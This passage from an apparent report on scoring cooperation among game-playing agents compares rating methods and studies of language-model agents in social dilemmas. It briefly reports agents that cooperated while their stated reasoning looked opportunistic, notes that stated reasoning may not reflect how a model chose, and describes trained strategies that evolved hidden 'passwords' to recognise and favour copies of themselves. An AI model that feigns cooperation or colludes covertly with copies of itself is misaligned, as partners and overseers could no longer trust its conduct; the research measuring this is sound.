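Scoring agents by their partners' points ranks the most exploitable strategy first. AllC's partners earn 2,200 points, but 1,000 of those go to AllD, which gives nothing in return. Scoring by combined points has the same problem. When AllD exploits AllC, the pair earns 5 points a round, but when TFT retaliates against AllD, the pair earns only 2. Retaliation therefore lowers the score, even though the threat of it makes cooperating with TFT worthwhile. Scoring by the share of cooperative moves also penalises every defection against AllD.

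Counting only the lower score in each match puts TFT and Grim first. Against AllD, AllC earned nothing and so gets no credit, while TFT gets 199. This rule still favours agents that help both sides, but an agent can't improve its result by sacrificing itself.

Learned agents can also help their partners while doing worse themselves. Leibo and colleagues measured the background partners' average return as a secondary score, partly to indicate how an agent might affect people around it. Partners usually earned more with the prosocial agents, which did worse on the main score. In a version of the game of chicken, the partners' average return rose greatly, but their individual returns became slightly less equal, probably because not every partner found a prosocial agent to exploit. Reporting only the main score or only the partners' average return would give a misleading account of the prosocial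 agents.

Cooperation rates are also hard to define in complex games, where no move is labelled "cooperate". *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) defines cooperation as play that maximises the sum of both players' payoffs. Its agent calculates how much its partner has gained by defecting. If the gain passes a threshold, the agent stops cooperating until the partner has lost more than it gained, and then resumes. Because the agent judges its partner by gains instead of particular actions, it doesn't punish harmless differences in style. A benchmark could count defections in the same way. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that defining cooperation by the sum of payoffs suits symmetric games better than games in which players also disagree about how to divide the gains.

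### Measuring the qualities separately

Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted an agent that begins by cooperating, avoids exploitation, returns to cooperation after a conflict and is simple for a partner to understand. A single total can hide a failure on any of these. The four strategies can illustrate how an organiser might report most of them separately. (These measures are an illustration and not taken from their article.)

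| | Points with a copy of itself | Points lost to AllD by not always defecting | Partner's gain from always cooperating instead of always defecting | Combined points of two copies after one slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AllC** | 600 | 200 | −400 | 1,199 |
| **AllD** | 200 | 0 | −200 | 403 |
| **TFT** | 600 | 1 | 396 | 1,100 |
| **Grim** | 600 | 1 | 396 | 806 |

AllC cooperates well with its copy and recovers from mistakes, but it loses 200 points to AllD and rewards partners for defecting. AllD is safe from exploitation but does poorly on everything else. TFT and Grim differ only in the last column. An organiser who cares most about recovering from mistakes might prefer AllC to Grim, but one who expects hostile partners would not.

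*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) separates two of these qualities in a much larger game. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate and fight over territories called supply centres, and only one can win outright. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, each player instead earns welfare points every year equal to its supply centres minus its military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, with no declared winner. Everyone can therefore gain by disarming, but a player with no army may lose its territory.

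Mukobi and colleagues first measure how well copies of the same agent do together. They use Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' average yearly points instead of adding them. One player with no points makes the product zero, so a group can't score well if some players take everything from another. They then measure exploitability by replacing one or two of the copies with agents designed to take advantage of the others.

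Most of the language-model agents that Mukobi and colleagues tested achieved high welfare by disarming together but were highly exploitable. Those models are now old, but the result shows why one measure isn't enough. Self-play alone can't distinguish AllC from TFT, since each earns 600 points when playing a copy of itself. Mukobi and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of the game, disarming earlier can be better for everyone and still stable if the other players coordinate to punish anyone who rearms. So high welfare and resistance to exploitation are compatible, at least in that version.

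Negotiation scores can also separate the value a deal creates from the share each side claims. The same applies to the prisoner's dilemma. AllD and AllC together create 1,000 points, all of which go to AllD. TFT and AllC create 1,200 and get 600 each. Reporting both figures shows whether an agent did well by enlarging the total or by taking more of it.

### Scoring what agents say and think

Even a full set of outcome measures can't show why an agent cooperated. It may have been building trust that it planned to betray later. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores language models on their stated reasoning and messages as well as their behaviour. The study tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games. Each model played the same pool of opponents with and without communication, with 50 runs for each pairing in each condition.

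Fixed rules set the behaviour score, which may combine points, wins, cooperation rates and other measures, depending on the game. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 judges the reasoning players give for their moves. A language-model judge also sorts messages into 15 types and helps assess whether they are effective and match the player's actions.

Models designed for extended reasoning often scored much higher for reasoning than for communication. On the hardest set of games, with hidden information and more use of language, the results for one such model and for people were:

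| | Behaviour | Reasoning | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

An organiser who looked only at the behaviour scores would see little difference. Xie and colleagues also found that some agents cooperated while their reasoning looked opportunistic, which they treat as a warning sign.

Xie and colleagues claim to measure only the quality and consistency of a model's stated reasoning, which may not reflect how the model chose its move. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the reasoning and was also one of the models tested. Four other models got higher reasoning scores than it did at every level, so it didn't obviously favour itself, but it could have other biases. Xie and colleagues report that their main findings held up when they changed the judge and when they compared its ratings with people's.

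Another problem is that the games include Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker that is usually a game of pure conflict, so a player has little reason to communicate honestly. Low communication scores there don't show a failure to cooperate. But the gap between reasoning and communication also appears in the prisoner's dilemma, where DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale scored 97 for reasoning and 74 for communication.

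### Who decides what good play is

The main weakness of background partners is that the organiser's choice of partners determines which behaviour does well. In a panel of only AllC and TFT, AllD earns the most points per match if AllC makes up more than 49.7% of the panel. Below that share, TFT, Grim and AllC tie for first. An organiser could therefore favour almost any style of play without changing the game or the scoring formula.

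A round-robin has the same problem, except that the contestants determine the field by entering. An organiser who chooses the panel can at least explain why each partner is on it, and no contestant can add 112 programs to it.

The best justification for a panel is usually that it reflects the setting where people will use the agents. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so it needs to test them in both cases. The same reasoning supports including visitor and resident scenarios, and partners that exploit, retaliate or make mistakes. When the organiser doesn't know how common each kind of partner will be, it can publish a separate score for each one. Readers can then apply their own weights, as they can with a table of pairings.

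Keeping the partners secret makes it harder to design an agent around them, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the panel was reasonable. An organiser can publish the partners after the contest and prepare new ones for the next. Leibo and colleagues propose adding newer learned agents to the background population as they improve. When the partners change, scores from different years are not directly comparable unless the organiser keeps some old partners or retests earlier agents with the new ones.

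The organiser can also check its panel of partners by running cross-play among the entrants, as in Concordia's final. If an agent does well with the organiser's partners but badly with other people's agents, as megamind did by Elo, the organiser should look for what the panel was missing. It can publish the cross-play results as a diagnostic but leave them out of the ranking, to avoid rewarding spite again.

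## Rating methods for a table of payoffs

Running every pairing produces a table of the points each agent earned against every other agent. Most readers want one number per agent instead, and the simplest is the agent's average points. But that average depends on how many times each kind of agent appears in the table, which can be accidental.

### Duplicates

In the four-strategy round-robin with self-matches, AllD finished last. Suppose someone enters a second copy of AllC:

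| | Total with one AllC | Total with two |
|---|---|---|
| **AllD** | 1,608 | 2,608 |
| **TFT** | 1,999 | 2,599 |
| **Grim** | 1,999 | 2,599 |
| **AllC** | 1,800 | 2,400 |

Adding an agent that plays exactly like an existing one moves AllD from last to first. Such duplication can happen by chance, for example when two language models from the same developer play almost identically, or it can be deliberate, as with Southampton's 112 programs.

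*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating method clone invariant if a copy of an agent gets the same rating as the original and adding the copy changes no other rating. An organiser who uses such a method can include all the data without first deciding which entries are redundant. The method also prevents anyone from raising an agent's rating by adding copies of an opponent it exploits.

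Clone invariance isn't always desirable, though. If agents like AllC are common where the winner will be deployed, adding a second AllC makes the field more realistic, and a clone-invariant method will predict the winner's payoffs there less accurately.

### Putting several games on one scale

When the table covers several games, their payoffs need a common scale, such as one where mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation is worth 1. *CoopEval* (Tewolde et al.) uses this scale. Before rescaling, each player gains 6 points in one of its games when both cooperate instead of both defecting, but only half a point in another.

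Many games have no obvious "everyone cooperates" outcome. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, rescale Atari video games much as Melting Pot rescaled its scenarios, with the worst tested agent at 0 and the best at 100. Here are both scales applied to the four strategies' average points per match, with self-matches:

| | Average points | Everyone defects = 0, everyone cooperates = 1 | Worst agent = 0, best agent = 100 |
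|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT, Grim** | 499.75 | 0.75 | 100 |
| **AllC** | 450 | 0.63 | 49 |
| **AllD** | 402 | 0.51 | 0 |

The first scale measures how much of the possible gain from cooperation an agent obtained. The second doesn't, because the best agent gets 100 whether it cooperated fully or hardly at all. If AllD withdrew, the other three agents would tie on 600 points and the second scale would have no range.

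### Treating each game as a voter

Voting rules avoid the scaling problem by using only the order of the scores. Each game acts as a voter whose ballot ranks the agents from highest to lowest score, and the organiser combines the ballots with one of several rules:

- **Copeland** gives an agent one point for each rival it beats on a majority of ballots and half a point for each tie.
- **Ranked pairs** starts with the largest majority and works down, adding each result to the ranking unless it contradicts the results already there.
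- **Maximal lotteries** sets up a zero-sum game in which two players each name an agent. A player's payoff is the number of ballots that favour its agent minus the number that favour the other player's. The solution is a mix of agents that no single agent beats on average, and each agent's rating is its average margin against that mix.

The Concordia organisers used three voting rules to check their ranking. All three put an agent first if it beats each rival on a majority of ballots, but they can disagree when the majorities form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

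If there is only one game, each opponent can be a voter instead. AllD ties 2–2 with every rival, as in the earlier comparison with background partners. TFT and Grim have 2 Copeland points each, AllD has 1.5 and AllC has 0.5. Adding a second AllC gives AllD another vote, so it beats every rival 3–2 and comes first under all three rules.

Ranked pairs and maximal lotteries are clone invariant for candidates but not for voters, so ten near-identical games get ten votes. Like match wins, votes also don't record margins.

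### Nash averaging

David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging in 2018 to deal with duplicate tasks as well as duplicate agents. As Lanctot and colleagues describe it, the organiser imagines a zero-sum game in which one player picks an agent to maximise the score and the other picks a task to minimise it. The organiser finds a Nash equilibrium of this game and rates each agent by its average score on the equilibrium mix of tasks. If there are several equilibria, the organiser uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. Duplicating a task doesn't change the ratings, because it only gives the second player another way to make the same choice.

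If the four strategies also serve as the tasks, the second player always picks AllD, which limits every agent to 200 points. The ratings are then 200 for AllD, 199 for TFT and Grim, and 0 for AllC. These ratings rank agents by their guaranteed minimum score, which suits chess but not the prisoner's dilemma.

The organiser could instead make the table zero-sum by recording only the margin of each match. The ratings are then 0 for AllD, −5 for TFT and Grim, and −1,000 for AllC. Adding copies of AllC changes neither this ranking nor the previous one, but both put AllD first even though it never cooperates.

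Lanctot and colleagues found a similar problem in their own tests. The second player chose the tasks on which agents scored worst, and the resulting ranking could be far from the correct one.

### Why mixed motives make equilibrium ratings harder

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. Mixed-motive games can have equilibria with very different payoffs. If everyone plays AllD, nobody gains by switching, because the best alternative earns 199 points instead of 200. If everyone plays TFT, nobody gains by switching either, because AllC and Grim also earn 600 and AllD earns 204. The ratings depend on which equilibrium the organiser uses:

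| | Points when everyone else plays AllD | Points when everyone else plays TFT |
|---|---|---|
| **AllD** | 200 | 204 |
| **TFT, Grim** | 199 | 600 |
| **AllC** | 0 | 600 |

AllD ranks first in one column and last in the other. Any mix of AllC, TFT and Grim is also an equilibrium if AllC makes up at most 49.7% of it. An organiser who rates agents by an equilibrium therefore needs a rule for choosing one, and the ranking can depend on that rule.

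### Letting successful agents spread

Replicator dynamics, a method borrowed from the study of evolution, repeatedly updates each agent's share of a population. The shares usually start equal. At each step, the organiser calculates every agent's average payoff against the current population, multiplies the agent's share by that payoff, and divides by the population's average payoff. An agent's share therefore grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less.

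From equal shares, the four strategies average 462.875 points, and the first step gives:

| | Share before | Average payoff | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AllC** | 25% | 450 | 24.3% |
| **AllD** | 25% | 402 | 21.7% |
| **TFT** | 25% | 499.75 | 27.0% |
| **Grim** | 25% | 499.75 | 27.0% |

AllD has less AllC to exploit in each later step. After ten steps, AllD is down to about 1% of the population, which settles at roughly 24% AllC and 38% each of TFT and Grim. The organiser can then score each agent by its payoff against this final population. AllC, TFT and Grim each score 600, and AllD scores about 397.

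These scores still reflect how much agents gain from cooperation, but no longer reflect how easily AllC can be exploited. AllC now ties with TFT because the only agent that exploited it has disappeared.

The starting shares can also decide the result, although they don't always. With two copies of AllC at the start, AllD's share grows for two steps before it falls, but the final order is the same. In a field of one TFT and many copies of AllD, however, TFT grows only if it makes up more than 1 in 397 of the population, so 397 copies of AllD would be enough to drive it out.

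### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues wanted a clone-invariant method that works for games with any number of players and any payoffs. Their deviation ratings use coarse correlated equilibria. Suppose a coordinator draws a combination of strategies at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and assigns each player one strategy. Before seeing the draw, a player can opt out and commit to one fixed strategy instead. The probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by opting out.

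A strategy's rating is the change a player should expect from opting out in favour of it:

rating of a strategy = expected payoff from always playing it − expected payoff from following the coordinator

No rating can be above zero, since otherwise someone would gain by opting out. To choose among the equilibria, Marris and colleagues look for the one that players would lose most by leaving:

1. Find the probabilities that make the highest of all the ratings as low as possible.
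2. Fix the ratings that can't go any lower.
3. Repeat for the remaining strategies until every rating is fixed.

Each round is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Several sets of probabilities may give the same ratings, but the ratings are unique.

Adding a copy of a strategy doesn't change the ratings, because opting out to play the copy pays the same as opting out to play the original. The coordinator can divide the original's probability between the two in any way without changing anyone's expected payoff. The same set of ratings is therefore possible with or without the copy, and the procedure picks the same one.

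For the four strategies, a calculation that isn't in the article gives ratings of −66.7 for AllD, TFT and Grim and −132.8 for AllC. The coordinator assigns AllC to one player and AllD to the other about 66% of the time, and otherwise assigns both players TFT or Grim. Players average about 534 points, compared with 467 if they reject their assignments and play AllD or TFT, and 401 if they reject them and play AllC.

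Marris and colleagues argue that equilibria tend to have higher payoffs when players would lose by leaving them. In this example, however, the procedure selects an arrangement in which AllD regularly exploits AllC, even though everyone would earn more, 600 points, by playing TFT. It does not select TFT because a player could then switch to AllC or Grim without losing points.

Deviation ratings also leave out much of what makes cooperation valuable, because they measure how much a player loses by changing its own strategy, not how much it gains from having a cooperative partner. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings stay the same if every agent's payoff against a given opponent changes by the same amount. If the organiser subtracts 500 points from whatever an agent earns against TFT, two copies of TFT earn 100 points each, less than two copies of AllD, but every rating stays the same.

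One experiment started with eight random strategies for each player. The strategies were repeatedly rated, and the worst quarter were replaced with new random ones each time. In a bargaining game called Sheriff, selecting by deviation rating brought the population closer to equilibrium, while selecting by average payoff did not. Average payoffs fell by about the same amount with either method.

Applied to the same table of matches, the five methods produce five different orders:

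| Method | Order of the four strategies | Effect of a second AllC | Size of mutual gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points | TFT and Grim, AllC, AllD | AllD moves to first | Kept |
| Copeland, with opponents as voters | TFT and Grim, AllD, AllC | AllD moves to first | Discarded |
| Nash averaging on margins | AllD, TFT and Grim, AllC | None | Discarded |
| Payoff after replicator dynamics | AllC, TFT and Grim (tied), AllD | Order unchanged | Kept |
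| Deviation ratings | AllD, TFT and Grim (tied), AllC | None | Mostly discarded |

### Three measures in CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues compared three of these methods on language models, using average payoff, payoff after replicator dynamics and deviation ratings. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without extended reasoning. All date from 2025 or earlier. The models played four social dilemmas:

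- **The prisoner's dilemma**, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- **The traveler's dilemma**, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 and the lower price wins a bonus. Both do well at 5, but each has a reason to undercut the other, until both end up at 2.
- **A trust game**, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.
- **A public goods game**, in which three players choose whether to pay into a pool that grows by half and is then shared equally.

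The prompts left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels to make it harder for a model to rely on what it had read about the games.

Each game appeared in its plain one-shot form and with several additions meant to support cooperation:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with 80% probability after each round, and they can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see the new partner's recent history. In one version, they also see the history of that partner's earlier partners.
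- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator move for them. Its plan is public, and might be to cooperate if everyone has delegated and to defect otherwise.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree to pay one another depending on what each does.

For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals themselves and then voted on which one to use.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that self-interested players can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium with each kind of addition. For repetition and reputation, this holds as long as future rounds matter enough. Universal defection is still an equilibrium, so theory alone doesn't predict which equilibrium the models will reach.

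Every combination of models was run three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. The table shows the average payoff across the four games, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. "After selection" means after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, using a version that adjusts the shares slightly differently from the one above.

| | Equal shares of each model | After selection |
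|---|---|---|
| No addition | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

With nothing added, five of the six models defected almost every time, with or without extended reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about a fifth of the time. It ranked last on all three measures because they are based on a player's own payoff, which cooperating lowers in a one-shot dilemma.

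The average for repetition hides large differences between games. The figure is 0.89 for the trust game and 0.77 for the prisoner's dilemma, but only 0.36 for the traveler's dilemma and 0.33 for the public goods game. In the last two, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round.

The rise from 0.587 to 0.992 came only from changes in the population shares. Each model's results against the others stayed the same, so the rise doesn't show that any model learned to cooperate. Part of it probably comes from successful models meeting more copies of themselves. In the traveler's dilemma, Gemini with reasoning averaged 3.48 points in the equal population and the full 5 after selection. The figure after selection is useful if people will keep switching to whichever model does best, but the figure for equal shares is the better guide to how these models cooperate with different partners.

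### Where the measures disagree

The results with contracts show how much the choice of measure can matter. The last column, which isn't from *CoopEval*, gives the order under Copeland with each of the four games counted as a voter. Ranked pairs gives the same order. Maximal lotteries also puts Gemini without reasoning first, but puts Qwen second because Qwen is the only model that outscores Gemini without reasoning in any game.

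| | Average payoff | Payoff after selection | Average rank by deviation rating (lower is better) | Place by vote of the four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no reasoning | 1.138 | 0.999 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Gemini, reasoning | 1.055 | 0.979 | 3.2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Qwen | 0.778 | 0.714 | 4.4 | 5 |
| Claude | 0.557 | 0.798 | 3.2 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.372 | 4.8 | 6 |

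All four methods put Gemini without reasoning first or joint first and GPT-4o last, but they disagree about Claude. It ranks fifth by average payoff because of the public goods game, where it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point players get if everyone defects. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" when contracts are available. In a vote, that result affects only one ballot out of four. The average better reflects how much Claude lost, but Claude's payoff in this game varied widely over the three runs, so its fifth place is uncertain.

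An average above 1 means a model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Contract payments only move points between players, so Gemini's 1.138 includes points that others gave up. A model can therefore raise its average payoff by getting favourable terms as well as by cooperating.

Qwen's results in the public goods game with contracts show the effect of selection. In one run that Tewolde and colleagues plot, Qwen ranked second best in the equal population and second worst after selection, because its payoff had depended on models that later declined. Averaged over all three runs, it fell less sharply, from first to third.

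Deviation ranks can make small differences look large. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.82 points and Gemini with reasoning averaged 1.77. After selection, both earned about 1.93. Their average deviation ranks, however, were 1.5 and 4.3.

With reputation, Tewolde and colleagues could report only average payoff, because the other two measures need a score for each pairing, and under reputation the result of a pairing depends on the players' earlier partners. Qwen had the highest average in both versions and Gemini without reasoning had the lowest, which is almost the reverse of the order with contracts. These figures don't show whether Qwen's lead would survive selection.

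They also used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons that models gave for their moves, excluding Gemini without reasoning because it gave no reasons. Most reasons involved maximising the model's own payoff, and models almost never mentioned wanting to beat the other player. This is consistent with the instruction to maximise their own points, and suggests that these models didn't treat the games as contests.

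### Choosing which matches to run

Filling in a full table is expensive when the agents are language models. The number of pairings grows with the square of the number of agents, and a three-player game requires every combination of three. Lanctot and colleagues therefore study how to rank agents from partial data. In each round, an algorithm picks a task and two agents, receives one score for each agent, and updates its ranking. A good algorithm reaches an accurate ranking after few rounds.

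The study compared many algorithms on artificial data and on recorded scores from 57 Atari games, each with eight agents. The table shows the percentage of agent pairs ranked in the wrong order, averaged over 10,000 rounds. In these tests, the agents' order from best to worst was mostly the same across the artificial tasks.

| | Artificial data | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 26.0% |
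| Elo | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Copeland | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Ranked pairs | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Maximal lotteries | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Nash averaging | 8.8% | 10.6% |

Soft Condorcet Optimization adjusts the ratings step by step to reduce disagreement between the ranking and the pairwise results. The Atari figure for Nash averaging comes from a version that updates after every score. Ranking by average score went from the best method to the worst on Atari, even after the scores were rescaled, and Lanctot and colleagues advise caution when combining scores across tasks.

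However, the Atari comparison favours methods that use only rankings. Atari has no known correct order of agents, so Lanctot and colleagues used as their standard the order that disagreed least with the rankings from the individual games. Under that standard, a very large win counts the same as a narrow one.

Most of the algorithms chose tasks at random. One instead chose a small group of tasks whose rankings represented those of the rest, and it had the lowest error on artificial data when the rankings differed more between tasks. This could help an organiser who has hundreds of scenarios but can run only some of them.

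None of these tests involved mixed-motive games. In Atari, an agent's score doesn't depend on which other agents the algorithm picks. The same is true of focal agents with fixed background partners, so the methods should apply fairly directly to that design. In a round-robin, however, each score depends on the opponent, and a method that skips some pairings could miss the only opponent that exploits an agent.

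### Equilibria from rankings alone

Sometimes an organiser has no payoffs, only judgements that one result was better than another. *Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium for this case. Each player only needs to rank its own options for every choice the others might make. Each ranking is a ballot, weighted by how often the others make that choice, and a voting rule picks the player's best response. The players are in equilibrium if each uses only options that win its vote.

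Gemp and colleagues applied this to Atari by giving each agent one of four grades on every game. An agent called Rainbow ranked highest, as it had in earlier work that gave every game an equal vote. The new ranking is a more demanding test because it allows for an opponent who chooses games to make the agents look bad.

For the four strategies, everyone playing AllD and everyone playing TFT are both still equilibria, so the organiser has to choose between them. Cooperation also spreads much less easily without the payoffs. In a population of AllD and TFT, a player who knows the points should switch to TFT once it makes up more than 1 in 397 of the population, because TFT scores 1 point less than AllD against AllD and 396 more against TFT. A player who knows only the rankings gives both differences the same weight, so it should switch only when TFT makes up more than half.

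## Whether the results hold for learned agents

Most of the evidence about points and wins comes from hand-written strategies. With learned agents, different strategies might succeed, the two scoring rules might no longer give conflicting results, and agents might not act on the incentives a rule creates. There is good evidence about which strategies succeed and how the rules' results differ, but much less about incentives.

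### Trained strategies in a large field

Knight and colleagues combined the programs from Axelrod's second tournament with the Axelrod library to make a field of 272 strategies. Eleven of the top 16 were trained, which means a computer had tuned them by trial and error. The winner was one of these eleven and averaged 2.802 points a round. Borufsen's program did best among the original entries, finishing 16th.

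The leading strategies cooperated with one another but much less with weaker entries, which they appeared to exploit. The top 16 cooperated in 70–82% of rounds, compared with 63% for the whole field. Cooperation still helped, but the leading strategies don't fit Axelrod's advice to avoid envy, meaning trying to outscore the opponent. Knight and colleagues find that they better fit the principles of an earlier analysis, which recommend being "a little envious", being nice when there is no noise, responding to both cooperation and defection, and adapting to the field.

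Harper and colleagues report that each of these strategies began as a template with adjustable settings. The template that won both their own tournament and the 272-strategy one is a 64-row lookup table that gives the next move for each combination of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the player's own last two. Other templates include small neural networks and finite-state machines, which switch between a fixed number of internal states during a match. An evolutionary algorithm makes altered copies of a strategy, plays them against a large set of opponents, keeps the highest scorers and repeats the process. The aim was always to maximise the strategy's own points.

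In Harper and colleagues' tournament of 176 strategies, trained strategies took the first 11 places. The best of them never defected first but retaliated quickly and gained from opponents that tried defecting. An agent that answers one defection with several can finish ahead without starting a conflict.

The trained strategies had an advantage, because their training opponents came from the same library as most of their tournament opponents. When Knight and colleagues added the original programs, the top two strategies kept their places, but 209 of the 272 entrants still came from the library. The trained strategies also did less well in conditions that only some of them had trained for. With a 5% chance of error on each move, a hand-written program designed to handle noise won Harper and colleagues' tournament, and one of Axelrod's original entries came third in Knight and colleagues' field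 of 272.

The four simple strategies show how much the training opponents can matter. Consider a "prober" that defects in round 1. If the opponent also defected in that round, the prober keeps defecting. Otherwise it cooperates in round 2 and watches for retaliation. If there is none, it defects for the rest of the match. If there is, it cooperates again in round 3, and gives up only if the opponent defects in that round too. Its points over 200 rounds are:

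| | AllC | AllD | TFT | Grim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prober** | 998 | 200 | 599 | 202 | 1,999 |
| **TFT** | 600 | 199 | 600 | 600 | 1,999 |

The prober and the steady cooperator tie. The prober leads by 2,997 to 2,599 if the opponents include a second AllC, but trails by 2,201 to 2,599 if they include a second Grim instead. Training for points could therefore favour either exploitation or steady cooperation, depending on a single opponent.

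### Strategies written by language models

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked language models to write a complete strategy in advance instead of choosing one move at a time. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies each. GPT-4o then turned all of them into code, so that differences in coding ability wouldn't affect the comparison. The strategies played each other in round-robins of 1,000-round matches, some with a 10% chance of error on each move.

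They repeated this with three styles of prompt. One simply described the game, one also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and one presented the game as a real situation, such as trade talks, without using the language of game theory. With the simplest prompt and no noise, GPT-4o's strategies earned these average points per round. (The last column is a calculation that gives the three groups equal weight.)

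| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 2.05 |
| **Cooperative** | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.51 |
| **Neutral** | 1.55 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.51 |

The cooperative and neutral strategies usually opened with cooperation and then played roughly like tit for tat. The aggressive strategies had the lowest average score for both models and all three prompts, with or without noise. They also did poorly against 11 hand-written strategies.

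An aggressive strategy is still the best choice against another aggressive one, earning 1.81 points in the table where the others earn 1.55. Willis and colleagues also simulated populations of 12 agents in which successful agents gradually replaced the others. Aggression took over in 14% of the runs when a third of the agents started out aggressive, and in 66% when two thirds did. As with AllD and TFT, an agent's success depends partly on which kinds of agents are already common.

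### Why points and wins still disagree

GPT-4o's aggressive strategies came last on points but outscored their opponents, by 2.09 to 1.55 against cooperative strategies and by 2.26 to 1.55 against neutral ones. The same happened with the other two prompts. Claude's aggressive strategies also outscored their opponents with two of the three prompts, but with the simplest one the scores were within 0.03 points of each other. These are average margins because Willis and colleagues don't report how many matches each side won.

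The disagreement follows from the earlier formula, which applies to any kind of player. The gap between two players' scores equals (T − S) times the difference in how often they defected. When GPT-4o's aggressive and cooperative strategies played each other, the aggressive ones cooperated in 26% of rounds and the cooperative ones in 37%, a difference of 11 percentage points. Since T − S is 5, the formula predicts a gap of 0.55 points a round, close to the actual gap of 0.54.

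The relationship between wins and points across a whole tournament depends on which agents compete, because defecting more earns points against some opponents and loses them against others. The correlations that Rapoport and colleagues found in two tournaments therefore don't predict the correlation in a tournament of language models.

Rankings by points and by wins can be far apart when the best agents are trained. In Harper and colleagues' tournament, none of the top 15 strategies by points was in the top 15 by wins. Those top scorers each won an average of 32 to 57 of their 175 matches, while AllD won about 162.

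The rules can also agree, as they do in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Opponents have no chance to respond, so defecting more often raises both an agent's own points and its lead. Without self-matches, the agent that defects most will on average come first under either rule. This fits the one-shot results in *CoopEval*, where GPT-4o cooperated far more than the other models and earned the least. An organiser who compared the two rules only on one-shot games could wrongly conclude that they are interchangeable.

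Repeated games are the better test, and it helps if the organiser publishes what both players earned. Tewolde and colleagues publish this for pairings of language models, so readers can work out which models earned more than the other player on average, as well as which earned the most.

### Training agents for a different objective

A direct test of incentives would train or prompt the same agent twice, once to earn as many points as possible and once to finish ahead of its opponent, and change nothing else. We found no published experiment that does exactly this, but one comes close.

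In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) trained strategies to take over a simulated population. Every member plays every other. The program then picks one member to copy, with probability proportional to its points, and replaces a random member with the copy. This repeats until only one strategy is left. A strategy's chance of being copied depends on its share of all the points, so it benefits when its rivals earn less.

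Harper and colleagues' tournament included strategies of the same design with each objective:

| Design | Objective | Points per round | Average wins out of 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eight-row lookup table (Winner12)** | Own points | 2.85 | 40 |
| **Eight-row lookup table (Winner21)** | Taking over | Not in top 15 | 140 |
| **16-state machine (Evolved FSM 16)** | Own points | 2.95 | 57 |
| **16-state machine (TF1)** | Taking over | Not in top 15 | 136 |
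| **16-state machine (TF2)** | Taking over | Not in top 15 | 138 |

(The two lookup tables come from earlier research. Training for points reproduced the first, and training for takeover produced strategies nearly identical to the second.)

The strategies trained to take over won far more matches, even though they weren't trained to win matches. This is fairly strong evidence that learned agents adapt to a reward for relative success. The training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. For example, the takeover candidates started as half of a population of 10 or 12, so they met copies of themselves in training.

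TF1 and TF2 also learned to recognise those copies. TF1 opens with two cooperations and a defection, then normally cooperates only if its opponent made the same moves. TF2 has a similar password. These passwords emerged from training, whereas Southampton's team wrote its passwords by hand. A third machine, trained with a little noise, developed no password. The noise may have made a password less useful, but that machine also had fewer states and trained in a smaller population.

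Population size also mattered. Knight and colleagues measured how often a single newcomer takes over from another strategy. In a population of two, where the newcomer only has to beat its one opponent, AllD ranked second out of 164 strategies. With three members, AllD fell out of the top 16, and with seven, the 16-state machine trained for points came first. This agrees with the earlier calculation that an opponent's losses are worth less as the field grows.

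An agent trained to win matches against the four simple strategies would gain nothing by playing the prober instead of AllD, because no strategy can have a better win record than AllD against any mix of these opponents.

### Telling a language model what to aim for

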